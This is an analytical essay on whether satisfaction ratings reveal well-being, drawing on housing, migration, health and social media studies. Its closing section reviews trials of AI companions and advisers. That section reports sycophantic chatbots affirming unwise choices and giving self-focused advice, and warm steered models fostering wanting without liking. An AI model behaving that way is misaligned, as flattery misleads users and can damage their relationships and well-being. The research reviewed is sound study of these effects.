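| Satisfied with floor | 37 | 57 | 52 |
| Satisfied with walls | 30 | 59 | 43 |
| Satisfied with roof | 32 | 61 | 49 |
| Satisfied with protection from rain | 29 | 54 | 42 |
| Rooms with good floors | 44 | 62 | 61 |
| Rooms with good walls | 35 | 55 | 49 |
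| Rooms with good roofs | 43 | 60 | 58 |

The gain in satisfaction with quality of life fell from 20 percentage points at 16 months to 8 at 24 months, a 60 per cent decline. Satisfaction with the roofs dropped by 12 points, though they were almost as good as before. The walls may have deteriorated a little, but not enough to explain a 16-point drop in satisfaction with them. Incomes and possessions hadn't got worse.

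The 60 per cent figure is imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the 12-point drop runs from about 2 points to 22, so the true fade could be anywhere from a tenth of the gain to all of it. Galiani and colleagues also compared different settlements at months 16 and 24 rather than following the same families. TECHO had not chosen at random which settlements to serve first, although both sets had started out about equally satisfied. For the quality-of-life question, the researchers counted 84 missing answers from El Salvador as "satisfied", all from families without a new house. Leaving those answers out raises the initial gain to 26 points and keeps the share that faded about the same.

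Satisfaction also rose among families who did not get a house. Before building began, about 27 per cent of people were satisfied with their quality of life, compared with 53 per cent of the families without a house at the follow-up. The filled-in answers account for about five percentage points of that rise, and the rest has no obvious explanation. Without the lottery, a researcher would have attributed the whole rise to the houses.

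In the published version, Galiani, Gertler and Undurraga (2018) use a mathematical model to forecast that the whole gain would disappear by 28 months. Nobody had measured this, and the result depends on the choice of model. If the gain kept shrinking at the rate seen between the two groups, about 11 per cent a month, some 5 points would remain at 28 months. Galiani and colleagues also cite an American experiment, Moving to Opportunity, in which families who had moved to less poor neighbourhoods remained more satisfied 10 to 15 years later.

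Some psychologists had expected that people would not get used to having basic needs met, even though they might get used to a bigger car. This experiment suggests that they do, at least in part. But the families were adapting to an improvement, which doesn't show that they had been content in their shacks. Satisfaction with the old roofs had been below 20 per cent.

It is less clear what faded. The families may have enjoyed their houses less as the novelty wore off, or they may have been just as comfortable but recalibrated upwards, expecting more of a house. Galiani and colleagues note that random assignment balances out differences in how people use the satisfaction scale only if the house itself did not change how they use it. Having a dry floor for two years seems quite likely to change a family's idea of a satisfactory floor.

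On either reading, fading satisfaction would be a poor reason to stop building the houses. They still provide shelter, which an objective list theorist would count in full however used to it people are. A hedonist can count the pleasure of the first two years and whatever remains. If Burchardt's asymmetry holds for houses as well as incomes, the families' unhappiness at losing the houses would also last longer than their pleasure at getting them.

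The experiment also changes how equal ratings should be interpreted. Suppose a family in a shack and a family that has had a good house for ten years both say they are satisfied. Their answers could match because the first family has got used to the shack, as a reader of Sen would probably infer, or because the second has got used to its house and the first has not adapted at all.

### Women's acceptance of wife-beating

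Subordination is harder to study in this way because no program gives equality to people chosen at random, but surveys can at least record attitudes. In the Demographic and Health Surveys, which cover many poorer countries, interviewers ask whether a husband is justified in hitting or beating his wife if she burns the food, argues with him, goes out without telling him, neglects the children or refuses to have sex.

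A woman's "yes" to the question of whether a husband is justified in hitting his wife does not show that she has an adaptive preference or is content to be beaten, because the question does not ask what she wants. She may think that a husband is entitled to hit a wife who neglects the children and still badly want hers not to. She may also take the question to be about what people in her village consider justified, and answer it correctly.

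Schooling, television or a discussion group might lead women to reject wife-beating, but a change in their answers would not prove this, because they may only be trying to please different people. After months of discussions about violence, a woman knows which answer the organisers hope for, and a girl who has been to secondary school may have learnt what educated people are supposed to say. The earlier answers are no more trustworthy, because a woman whose mother-in-law is listening from the next room has good reason to say that husbands are entitled to hit their wives.

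The housing experiment carried a similar risk, because grateful families might have exaggerated their satisfaction. Galiani and colleagues therefore hired separate survey firms, whose interviewers said they were studying living conditions and never mentioned TECHO. That precaution would help less with attitudes to beating, because a woman who has learnt the expected answer can give it to any interviewer. Women's later actions are better evidence. The villagers in Andhra Pradesh went on to demand clean water and electricity, which politeness does not easily explain.

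### Khader on bargains under constraint

Behaviour can mislead an observer too, because, as Khader warns, a trade-off can be mistaken for a deformed preference. A woman may hand her wages to her mother-in-law and eat after everyone else without protest because, if she refused, she could lose her home, her children or the family's support when she is ill. She may value food and money as much as an observer does and have accepted the best arrangement available to her, though the observer might conclude that she has learnt to think little of herself.

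The two diagnoses call for different help. If the woman undervalues herself, a discussion group might help. If she is bargaining, lessons in self-respect won't teach her anything new, and acting on them could get her thrown out. She needs better terms, such as wages paid into her own account or somewhere else to live. Khader does not conclude that the bargain is fair, since other people's injustice has fixed the options. She also doesn't think every such case is a bargain. A pregnant woman who eats little because she believes it will make the birth easier is mistaken about what she is getting in return. Khader advises working out with the woman which of these is going on, instead of assuming that she cannot judge her own interests.

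One difficulty is that almost any preference can be described as a bargain after the fact. People may also come to believe in a bargain they at first only accepted. The experiments on closed options suggest that people view a restriction more favorably once they are certain of it, and someone who has eaten last for thirty years may have come to think it right. Khader can accept this, because she allows that people sometimes undervalue parts of their own well-being, but it makes the woman's silence weak evidence for either diagnosis.

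Sen and Nussbaum seem to be right that deprivation and subordination can shape what people want and what they think they are entitled to, as with the women in Andhra Pradesh who had not considered themselves malnourished. It is less certain how often this happens, and the South African evidence is mixed. Their claim is weaker for satisfaction. People in Germany who became poor stayed dissatisfied, and the poorest people in Calcutta rated their lives below neutral in one study and only modestly above it in another. A poor person's low rating is therefore usually worth believing, but a high one is more doubtful, particularly from someone who has never lived any other way. Hardly any of these studies could observe such a person before and after a change.

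## What people choose when they can change their condition

Researchers can sometimes learn more about contented people by offering them a way out of their condition, or by asking what they would give up for one. If they would give up a lot to leave, or are glad afterwards that they left, their contentment did not mean they had lost nothing. A refusal is weaker evidence, because someone who turns down an offer may be well off already, but may also dread the upheaval or not know what they are refusing.

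### Trading years of life for health

Health economists usually ask people only to imagine escaping their condition. In a *time trade-off*, an interviewer might ask the woman with the spinal injury to choose between ten more years as she is and a shorter life in full health, then vary the length of the shorter life until she finds the two equally good. *Health-Related Quality of Life of Patients with Epidermolysis bullosa and Carers*, a study of a blistering skin disease, describes the scoring, which divides the number of healthy years by ten. If she finds eight healthy years as good as ten in her present health, the value of her present health is 8 ÷ 10 = 0.8. If she would give up no time, the value is 1.

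By this measure, curing her for ten years would add 10 × (1 − 0.8) = 2 healthy years. In *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility*, Loewenstein and Ubel (2008) note that Britain uses such values, taken from the general public, to help decide which new drugs to pay for.

They also describe colostomy patients whose moods were similar to those of people without colostomies. When interviewers asked these patients to imagine having 120 months to live, the median patient would give up 18 to be rid of the colostomy, which values life with a colostomy at 0.85 of life without one. In an older study, many dialysis patients said they would give up more than half their remaining years, a value below 0.5.

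A hedonist can answer that these patients would give up too many years of life for a cure because they overestimate how much happier it would make them, as Riis and colleagues' dialysis patients seemed to. Loewenstein and Ubel have some evidence against this. They asked people to think about how their own feelings had faded after past events, then to imagine having a disability. The exercise raised people's ratings of life with paraplegia or an amputated leg, but did not significantly change how many years of life they would give up to avoid either. Loewenstein and Ubel conclude that people also care about meaning and about what they are able to do, even when neither affects their mood. This conclusion is plausible, but the participants were only imagining a disability, and the exercise may have only partly corrected their mistake about how they would feel.

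The finding that patients would give up some years of life is more reliable than the number of years they would give up. In another of the studies that Loewenstein and Ubel describe, people compared patients who all spent their last 30 days in intensive care. The median respondent would give up more than seven months of healthy life for a single improvement to that month, such as less pain. Loewenstein and Ubel take this to mean that people care about how a life ends out of proportion to how long the ending lasts. It could also mean that people are bad at judging how many months of life an improvement is worth to them.

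### Patients' values and the public's

*Patient and general population values for luminal and perianal fistulising Crohn's disease* compares about 200 people with Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the bowel, with 221 members of the public. Both groups valued the same four descriptions of the disease. Two of these included fistulas, which are abnormal channels that open near the anus.

| Described condition | Patients' value | Public's value | Patients who would give up no time | Public who would give up no time |
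|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, with fistulas | 0.69 | 0.59 | 28% | 9% |
| Severe | 0.73 | 0.65 | 30% | 10% |
| Mild, with fistulas | 0.80 | 0.80 | 38% | 30% |
| Mild | 0.87 | 0.88 | 58% | 56% |

Patients gave the severe conditions higher values, but nearly all the difference comes from people who refused to give up any time. Among those who would give up some, the average value for severe disease without fistulas works out at 0.61 in both groups. A patient who refuses may think severe Crohn's disease is no worse than full health, but it seems at least as likely that he just won't trade away years of his life. A value of 1 is therefore poor evidence that a patient has lost nothing.

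Other comparisons have mixed results on whether patients or the public give higher values. *Comparison of General Population, Patient, and Carer Utility Values for Dementia* cites a meta-analysis in which patients and the public valued described conditions almost identically overall, though patients gave lower values in time trade-offs. *Using Surveys to Calculate Disability-Adjusted Life-Years* cites a larger, more recent meta-analysis that found differences between the two groups. In the earlier meta-analysis, patients gave higher values when they rated their own health and the public rated a description, much as in Lacey and colleagues' study of lung patients.

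### Wrong memories and wrong predictions

Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006), in *Misremembering colostomies?*, used the time trade-off to measure how people valued life with a colostomy. They surveyed 95 people who had one, 100 whose colostomies had been reversed, and 567 members of the public. Former patients valued life with a colostomy much less than current patients did, and about as much as the public did. Both patient groups had lived with and without a colostomy, so experience of both conditions was not enough to make them agree.

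Smith and colleagues suspect that the former patients relied on a general belief about how colostomies affect people's lives instead of remembering their own experience. But the former patients may have accurately remembered a worse time than people with permanent colostomies have. Their own colostomies had been reversible, and people seem to adapt faster to permanent ones, as Smith and colleagues found when they followed patients after bowel surgery. Ratings made while the former patients still had the bag would have helped to settle this.

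Where researchers do have earlier ratings, they sometimes find that people's memories are badly wrong. In *Breast cancer survivors' recollection of their quality of life*, women remembered their earlier condition as worse than they had reported at the time on seven of ten scales. Their average score for coping with work and other daily roles had been 72 out of 100, but they remembered it as 41. Their memory of their overall quality of life, however, did not differ significantly from what they had reported. *Agreement between retrospectively and contemporaneously collected patient-reported outcome measures* found that hip and knee patients remembered their health before surgery as only slightly worse than they had reported at the time.

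People can also be wrong about how much their health will improve. In interviews for *Characterizing the Experiences and Educational Needs of Patients and Caregivers*, some kidney patients and carers said they had expected a transplant to be a cure and were disappointed to learn that it was another form of treatment. *Anticipated adaptation or scale recalibration?* reports a similar error among 44 people with spinal cord injuries, who rated their health on a scale from 0 to 1. Between the first and third interviews, they expected a gain of 0.16 and reported a gain of 0.06. Between the second and third, they expected a gain of 0.08, but their ratings fell by 0.02. Looking back, they nevertheless remembered improving by 0.06 since the second interview. These changes are small enough that they could be partly due to chance, and some of the patients may have begun rating their health more strictly.

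Suppose a man rates his life 6 with a colostomy and 7 after surgeons reverse it. Before the operation he expected a 9, and a year later he remembers his life with the bag as a 4. He is right to be glad he had the operation, but his rating rose by one point, not the three he expected and now remembers.

People can also be wrong to stay as they are. A patient who has given up on a cure might turn down an operation that would help because they underestimate its value, as people in the sour-grapes experiments underestimated the value of a top score.

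### The Tongan migration lottery

People who choose to leave usually differ from those who stay, so comparing the two groups does not show the effect of leaving. For migrants from Tonga, a lottery largely solved this problem. From 2002, New Zealand admitted up to 250 extra Tongans a year, chosen at random from the applicants. About one in ten applicants won, and winners still had to find a job in New Zealand.

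In *Miserable Migrants?*, Stillman, Gibson and colleagues (2012) interviewed 101 households that had won and moved and 124 that had lost, then reinterviewed as many as they could three years later. About 15 per cent of winners had not moved, perhaps because they were less employable, so leaving them out would have biased the comparison. The researchers therefore compared all winners with all losers and divided the difference by the share of winners who had moved. For example, if winners scored 2.55 points higher on average and 85 per cent of them had moved, the effect of moving would be 2.55 ÷ 0.85 = 3 points.

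| Effect of moving | After about one year | After about four years |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly wage (NZ$117 for those who lost, in the first year) | NZ$321 higher | About NZ$400 higher |
| How often they felt happy, 1 to 5 | No change | 0.8 lower |
| Four other questions on mental health, 4 to 20 | 1.8 better | About 3 better |
| Rung on a ladder from poorest to richest, 1 to 10 | Not asked | No change |
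| Rung on a ladder of respect, 1 to 10 | Not asked | 0.9 lower |

The migrants endorsed the move by their choices, since only one had gone back to Tonga within four years. They did worse on the happiness question but much better on the four others, which covered calm, cheerfulness, nervousness and feeling downhearted, so even a hedonist could not easily say whether the move was good for them. The loss of respect obviously came from their change of work. Many had been nurses, teachers or civil servants in Tonga, where they earned more than almost three quarters of workers, and they became farmhands, cleaners and labourers.

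The interviewers also asked the migrants where they had stood on the ladders in Tonga. Men remembered being about three quarters of a rung lower on the wealth ladder and two thirds of a rung lower on the respect ladder than at the time of the interview. Women remembered a similar rise in wealth but none in respect. Compared with people who had lost the lottery, however, the migrants had not risen on either ladder. Stillman and colleagues conclude that the migrants remembered their old lives as worse than they had rated them at the time, and that memory is an unreliable guide to change.

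But this is a form of the then-test, and someone who trusts that test would draw the opposite conclusion. The migrants may have judged both their old and new lives by New Zealand standards, while people in Tonga judged theirs by Tongan standards. That difference would hide a real gain. This seems the better reading for the ladder of wealth, because moving had roughly quadrupled household incomes. For the ladder of respect, the migrants' change of jobs is a good reason to believe the fall was real.

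### Paying people to leave social media

People with chronic illnesses would give up years of life to change their condition, whereas social media users want to be paid to leave the platforms, which seems to show that the platforms make their lives better. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when users leave. They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who were willing to leave for $25 a week. They offered a random 27 per cent of them $150 to stay off for the six weeks before the 2020 American election, and the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week.

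People who left Facebook for six weeks scored 0.060 standard deviations better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety than those who left for one week. For Instagram the improvement was 0.041 standard deviations, which was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for all the outcomes they tested. Both effects are small. The Facebook effect would move a typical user from the 50th percentile of emotional state to about the 52nd. Women aged 18 to 24 gained more from leaving Instagram (0.111 standard deviations), but the researchers had not planned that comparison. People who left Instagram spent no more time offline, because they gave all the time they saved to other apps.

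Even these small gains may not hold for everyone. Fewer than one per cent of the people Meta invited completed the study, and it excluded anyone who wanted more than $25 a week, who may be the people with most to lose. PsyPost's *Taking a break from social media does not improve mental health* describes a review that combined many trials and found no significant effect of a break on positive feelings, negative feelings or life satisfaction. These studies do show that people can ask for a substantial payment to give up something that does little or nothing for their mood.

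People who stay on Facebook may not be making a mistake. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) found that four weeks off Facebook raised people's well-being but left them knowing less about the news, and someone could reasonably accept a slightly worse mood to stay informed. Still, the break seems to have changed some minds. Afterwards people used Facebook less, and according to Chicago Policy Review's *Are We Better Off with Less Social Media?*, the payment they wanted for leaving fell by 14 per cent. Lack of self-control may also explain some of the use. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) notes that many people say they spend more time on social media than they would like.

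In the newest trial of this kind, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 ChatGPT users to stop using AI for either two weeks or one day. Most of them used it mainly for productivity. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations and saw more people in person, but their emotional state did not differ significantly. Two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered again. Some participants said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions that they would otherwise have put to an AI. A satisfied user could easily miss the loss of these conversations, because the assistant answers the questions well.

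### The collective trap

In all these trials, one person leaves while nearly everyone they know stays. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, argues that such trials cannot measure the effects of mass adoption. A teenager who quits still lives among friends who arrange their social lives online, so quitting may make her lonelier. Three weeks away may also be too short to undo a years-long habit of comparing herself with others.

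In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on both kinds of leaving for four weeks. The students' answers could determine real payments, which gave them a reason to answer honestly. The researchers told them that a mass deactivation would go ahead at their university if two thirds of its students signed up.

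| Average price for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment users wanted to leave alone | $59 | $47 |
| Payment users wanted to leave if the other participants were leaving too | $40 | $36 |
| What users would pay for all participants, including themselves, to leave | $28 | $10 |
| What non-users would pay for the participants to leave | $67 | $39 |

The first and third rows are consistent because they compare Instagram with different things. Suppose a student values a month in which nobody at her university uses Instagram at $0. By these averages, a month in which everyone uses it, including her, is worth −$10, and a month in which she alone does without it is worth −$10 − $47 = −$57. She stays on Instagram because −$10 is better than −$57, although she would be better off if it did not exist. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a *collective trap*, in which each user makes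 a sensible choice given what the others do but cannot avoid this loss by leaving alone. They estimate that 64 per cent of active TikTok users and 48 per cent of active Instagram users would be better off if the platform did not exist.

To check whether the students just disliked technology companies or had misunderstood the questions, Bursztyn and colleagues repeated the experiment with map apps, where being the only person without one matters less. Users still put a positive value on keeping them. In the published version, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) report the same reversal for TikTok and Instagram. The evidence is weaker in that few of these students can have known a campus without social media, so the price they put on one is a prediction, and such predictions are often wrong.

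The way researchers ask for a price also affects the answer. In *Social media, wasting time, and product traps*, Sunstein (2026) reports that people would pay far less to use a platform than they would demand to stop using it. He suspects many of them think they are wasting their time there. But people often demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, so the gap may be weak evidence about social media in particular.

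The user who stays on Instagram has chosen the best option open to her, as has the woman in Khader's work who hands over her wages. An observer who knows only what they chose cannot tell whether those options are good.

### When a choice is good evidence

A choice is more informative when the person has recently lived in both conditions. They must also be able to leave and afford to do so, and where the harm comes from being left out, others must be able to leave with them. Researchers then need to measure the person's well-being after the change and compare it with ratings from before or with a similar group that did not change. Being glad to have left is not enough, because people may remember their old life as worse than it was.

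The woman with the spinal injury could make a choice like this if the council lent her an accessible flat for six months while her parents kept her room free. Researchers could sample her mood through the day in both homes and then ask where she wanted to live. If she kept the flat and her days were better there, she had been missing something that her rating of 6 did not show. If she went back to her parents and was happier with them, she was probably right that a flat would be lonely.

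She might also keep the flat even if her mood was no better. Loewenstein and Ubel doubt that either choice or mood alone can settle such cases, and would weigh the two differently depending on the decision. A council deciding whether to build accessible flats would have good reason to weigh her choice heavily, because she would have made it after trying both homes.

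## Satisfaction and well-being in trials of AI companions and advisers

People who talk to an AI companion every evening are choosing it over other things they could do, and many would say they enjoy it, but they may be no better off. Several research teams have tested this by randomly assigning people to different kinds of AI, then measuring how much they liked it and their well-being.

### Liking and wanting

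Psychologists distinguish *liking*, the pleasure an experience gives, from *wanting*, the drive to seek it again. The two usually go together, but people can want something they don't much like. Someone may check their phone more often than last year but enjoy it less. In severe addiction, people keep pursuing a drug that they hardly enjoy and that is ruining their lives. In such cases, a person's repeated choice of something is poor evidence that they enjoy it.

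Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, looked for this separation among 2,028 British adults, who talked with a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The chatbot ran on Llama 3.1, an openly available language model, and the researchers varied how much it behaved like a friend. They did this with a *steering vector*, a set of numbers added to the model's internal activity as it produced each reply. Adding the vector made the model joke, claim to have feelings and experiences, and show interest in the user. Subtracting it made the replies formal and impersonal.

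Each person was randomly given one of five settings, from −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest), and kept it all month. Chance also decided whether they discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether the chatbot had summaries of their earlier conversations. The summaries made little difference to most results. This is how the two warm settings compared with the two cold ones, with ratings on scales from 0 to 100:

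| Outcome | Warm models compared with cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging, first session | 11 points higher |
| How engaging, twentieth session | 4 points higher |
| How helpful, whole month | No detectable difference |
| Feeling understood by the AI | 10 points higher |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6 points higher |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 6 points higher |
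| Emotional health after four weeks | No detectable difference |
| Social health after four weeks | No detectable difference |

The warm models' engagement advantage shrank from 11 points to 4, which looks like hedonic adaptation, but only about half of the drop came from people tiring of the warm models. Ratings of the warm models fell by 0.17 of a point per session, while ratings of the cold models rose by 0.19. Recalibration could explain some of this, since each person talked to only one version and may have come to rate it by that version's standards. People found the warm and cold models about equally helpful throughout, so the fact that helpfulness ratings did not converge doesn't support Kirk and colleagues' conclusion that only the pleasure wore off.

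Mood ratings are better evidence that some pleasure faded. People who discussed personal matters rated their mood before and after every conversation, and the improvement they got from warm models shrank over the month.

Kirk and colleagues measure wanting by separation distress, meaning sadness about the end of each week's conversations. This distress grew by about 2 points a week, and slightly faster with warm models. The measure is imperfect, because people can be sad that a holiday is over without wanting another. Most of the rise also came in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access to the chatbot. The stronger intention to seek AI companionship is closer to what psychologists mean by wanting. At the end of the study, 44 per cent of people chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, but the share was about the same for warm and cold models.

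### The 23 per cent

Kirk and colleagues also sorted people by whether their own liking and wanting had risen or fallen over the month:

| | Liked the AI more | Liked the AI less |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted it more | 45.2% | 23.0% |
| Did not want it more | 13.8% | 18.1% |

The researchers describe the 23 per cent who wanted the AI more while liking it less as showing signs of dependency, but chance alone could produce a similar figure. Overall, 68 per cent of people wanted the AI more and 41 per cent liked it less. If the two changes were unrelated, about 28 per cent would have done both (68 per cent of 41 per cent). The actual share was smaller, so liking and wanting tended to move together.

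The comparison between warm and cold models is more informative, because people were randomly assigned to them. For every 23 people given a warm model instead of a cold one, about one extra person ended up wanting the AI more and liking it less. That implies this happened to roughly 25 per cent of people with warm models and 21 per cent of those with cold ones, a modest difference that was statistically significant on a one-sided test (p = 0.025). When people had a warm model and also discussed personal matters, as users of companion apps usually do, the estimate was one extra person in every 11.

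People became most attached when warmth was at half strength (+0.5), and found the warmest version less appealing. The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and the median 2025 model scored about +0.3.

### Comparing a month of AI with a single session

Warm models did nothing for people's health compared with cold models, but both kinds could have helped, or both could have done harm. To find out, Kirk and colleagues used a second trial, in which 1,506 people from the same recruitment pool had a single session and answered the health questions again about a month later. People who had discussed politics with the AI all month had slightly better emotional health than this group, by 0.09 standard deviations, but those who had discussed personal matters were no better off.

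However, participants were not randomly assigned to the trials. People willing to sign up for a month of daily sessions may have steadier routines than people who sign up for a single session. The researchers adjusted for health at the start, but this can't remove differences in how participants' health would have changed anyway. The month-long group also earned money every week.

In the month-long trial, topics were assigned at random, and people assigned to talk about personal matters ended up with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than those assigned to talk about politics. This would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 48th. Kirk and colleagues suspect that the personal conversations did no direct harm but took up time that people could have spent better.

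At the end of the study, 93 per cent of participants agreed that they had enjoyed it. A hedonist would count that enjoyment as a benefit, but only while it lasted, which was at most ten minutes a day.

### Sycophantic AI and satisfaction with other people

*Sycophancy* is an AI system's tendency to affirm what users say or do, whether or not that is warranted. It often comes with warmth. Kirk and colleagues' model scored 37 per cent for sycophancy at the coldest setting they tried and 89 per cent at the warmest. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) separated sycophancy from warmth by giving several chatbots the same instructions about tone and varying only how they responded to the user's views.

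In the main trial, researchers randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it over three weeks about things they had done or were considering that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting their sleep.

People who used the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with their real-world social interactions at 5.51 on a 7-point scale, compared with 5.70 for people who used the neutral one. The difference is 0.2 standard deviations, which puts the average person in the sycophantic group at about the 42nd percentile of the neutral group. The researchers had planned this measure in advance but labelled it exploratory. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with others.

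Ibrahim and colleagues' participants may have raised their reference standard after three weeks with a listener that never got tired and always took their side. Their friends could then have seemed a little disappointing even if they were as kind as ever. By contrast, the woman with the spinal injury met people worse off than herself on the rehabilitation ward, so she could rate her own life higher.

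Some of the data support this. People who used the neutral chatbot felt better understood by other people than by the AI, by 0.56 of a point. With the sycophantic chatbot, that gap was only 0.13. Lower satisfaction was associated with a narrower gap, not simply with feeling understood by the AI. In a statistical model, the gap accounted for 41 per cent of the sycophantic chatbot's effect on satisfaction. But the trial randomised only which chatbot people used, so something else could have both narrowed the gap and lowered satisfaction. For example, a woman who quarrels with her sister could feel less understood by people and less satisfied with her social life, even if she never compares her sister with a chatbot.

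A higher standard might also have made people feel less understood by others, but Ibrahim and colleagues found no significant effect of this kind. Perhaps people judge their satisfaction against what they have come to expect, but make little comparison when they rate how well others understand them.

It is also possible that people's relationships really got worse. The sycophantic chatbot's advice was more self-focused and less considerate of others, and its users intended more strongly to follow it. A man who is told he was right to refuse to help his brother may well get on worse with him afterwards. In an additional study of 1,099 people, one sycophantic conversation did not make them blame the other person in a conflict more, but three weeks of such conversations might.

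If the brother is now colder, the man's lower rating reflects a real loss. If only the man's standard has risen, an objective list theorist would say that his relationship is as good as before, while a hedonist would ask whether he enjoys his brother's company less. We cannot tell from the rating alone which of these happened. The comparison with the neutral chatbot also does not show that people would have been more satisfied without any AI.

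In a separate study, 500 people had a conversation with each of the three kinds of chatbot, without being told which was which. When asked which one they most wanted to continue with, 54.6 per cent chose the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. Participants had exchanged only three messages with each chatbot, so they could not have noticed an effect on their friendships that takes weeks to appear. Developers who train models on ratings of single conversations also learn mainly about first impressions.

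### Advice that people follow

People can be satisfied with advice and follow it without gaining any particular benefit. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 British adults talk to OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group chatted about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of the advice group said they had followed the AI's advice, as did 59.5 per cent of the control group, since conversations about hobbies also produce suggestions.

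People who had discussed a problem had slightly lower well-being than the hobby group straight after the conversation, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. People who had followed the advice rated its effect on how they felt roughly one point higher on a 5-point scale than people who had not, but this gap was just as large in the hobby group. So when someone says they feel better since taking an AI's advice about their marriage, their report may be accurate even if the advice was not the cause. Perhaps people who are ready to make changes both follow advice and start to feel better.

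Luettgau and colleagues relied on participants' self-reports that they had followed the advice, and every group talked to an AI. Three weeks is also a short time for some advice to work. A man who sees a doctor about a mole because a chatbot told him to may benefit greatly without being any happier three weeks later.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) studied 992 people who talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot had summaries of their previous conversations, a second group's had a profile based on a long questionnaire, and a third group's had no personal information. In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot with each session and rated it as more competent and useful. Personalisation made no detectable difference to any of these.

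Repeated exposure therefore seemed to matter more than personalisation, but the evidence for its effect is weaker. The researchers randomly assigned who got a personalised chatbot, but they gave everyone five sessions, so they had no comparison group for exposure. Ratings might have risen because the later topics were more interesting, or because the analysis excluded people who didn't complete all five days, including anyone who gave up in annoyance.

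After the five days, people in two of the groups said they were less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice than before. The group whose chatbot used the questionnaire showed no decline. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot working from a questionnaire seems more like a machine, so people are less likely to treat it as a substitute for a friend. The study had no group without AI, so some of the decline could come from thinking about relationship problems for a week.

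Self-reports also differed from behaviour. People whose chatbot had summaries of earlier conversations did not rate themselves as more open than the others did, but the number of personal details in their messages grew faster over the five days.

### Trials that found benefits

The most encouraging results come from apps designed to improve well-being. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 486 undergraduates at three American institutions to use an app called Flourish or join a waiting list. The app's chatbot asks users how they feel, discusses it with them and suggests an activity, such as writing in a journal, taking a walk or paying someone a compliment. The researchers asked students in the app group to use it at least twice a week for six weeks, and these students used it on 3.5 days a week on average.

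By the sixth week, students with the app scored 0.33 standard deviations higher on positive feelings than those on the waiting list. Loneliness fell in both groups over the term, but faster among students with the app, whose sense of belonging and resilience also improved. A broad measure of flourishing, which included meaning and relationships, declined slightly among students on the waiting list and held steady among those with the app. Without the waiting list for comparison, this benefit would have looked like no change. The app had no detectable effect on negative feelings, depression, anxiety or stress.

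Students on a waiting list know they are getting nothing, while app users may expect to benefit, and that expectation may explain some of the gains. For most of the main outcomes, tests of whether the groups diverged over time gave p-values between 0.02 and 0.05, and with this many outcomes a few of the differences could be due to chance. Two of the researchers are employees and directors of the company that makes Flourish, and a third owns shares in it. The colleagues who recruited the students and collected the data had no such ties. The trial stopped at six weeks, so Cachia and colleagues could not tell whether the gains lasted.

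A newer trial did find benefits that lasted for months. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health*, studied 977 Israeli students who were in distress but not receiving treatment. For 12 weeks, they had access to Kai, a chatbot that offers exercises from several kinds of therapy, or attended weekly group therapy, or waited. These are their average well-being scores, on a scale from 0 to 100:

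| | Before | After 12 weeks | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kai | 54.9 | 61.4 | 61.0 |
| Group therapy | 52.4 | 53.1 | 53.0 |
| Waiting list | 53.0 | 50.4 | 49.3 |

Three months later, students who used Kai also had less anxiety and higher life satisfaction than both other groups. However, more than two thirds of their advantage in life satisfaction over the waiting-list group came from a decline in that group. Kai may have protected students through a difficult period, or those on the waiting list may have been disappointed at having to wait.

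All the results are self-reports, and only 64 per cent of the students answered the final survey. Kai did better than group therapy, but the groups had about 20 members each, so this does not mean that it would do better than an individual therapist. Kai also had backup from clinicians, who reviewed conversations that the software flagged as high-risk.

The loneliest students used Kai for 124 minutes a week, compared with 61 for the least lonely, and had a larger drop in anxiety. This counts against the idea that AI support is generally bad for lonely people. But Shoshani and colleagues did not track loneliness as an outcome, so these students may have felt calmer without spending any more time with other people.

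*Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) reports a benefit from a single session with a chatbot that helps people rethink their beliefs about a breakup. Among the 173 people who answered a month later, distress had fallen by 9.8 points in the chatbot group and 7.3 points in the control group. About three quarters of the chatbot group's improvement would therefore probably have come with time anyway, and a user who credited the chatbot with the whole recovery would be overestimating its effect.

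UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial with 296 first-term students. Each day, they texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with an AI designed to be an ideal supportive friend, or wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal.

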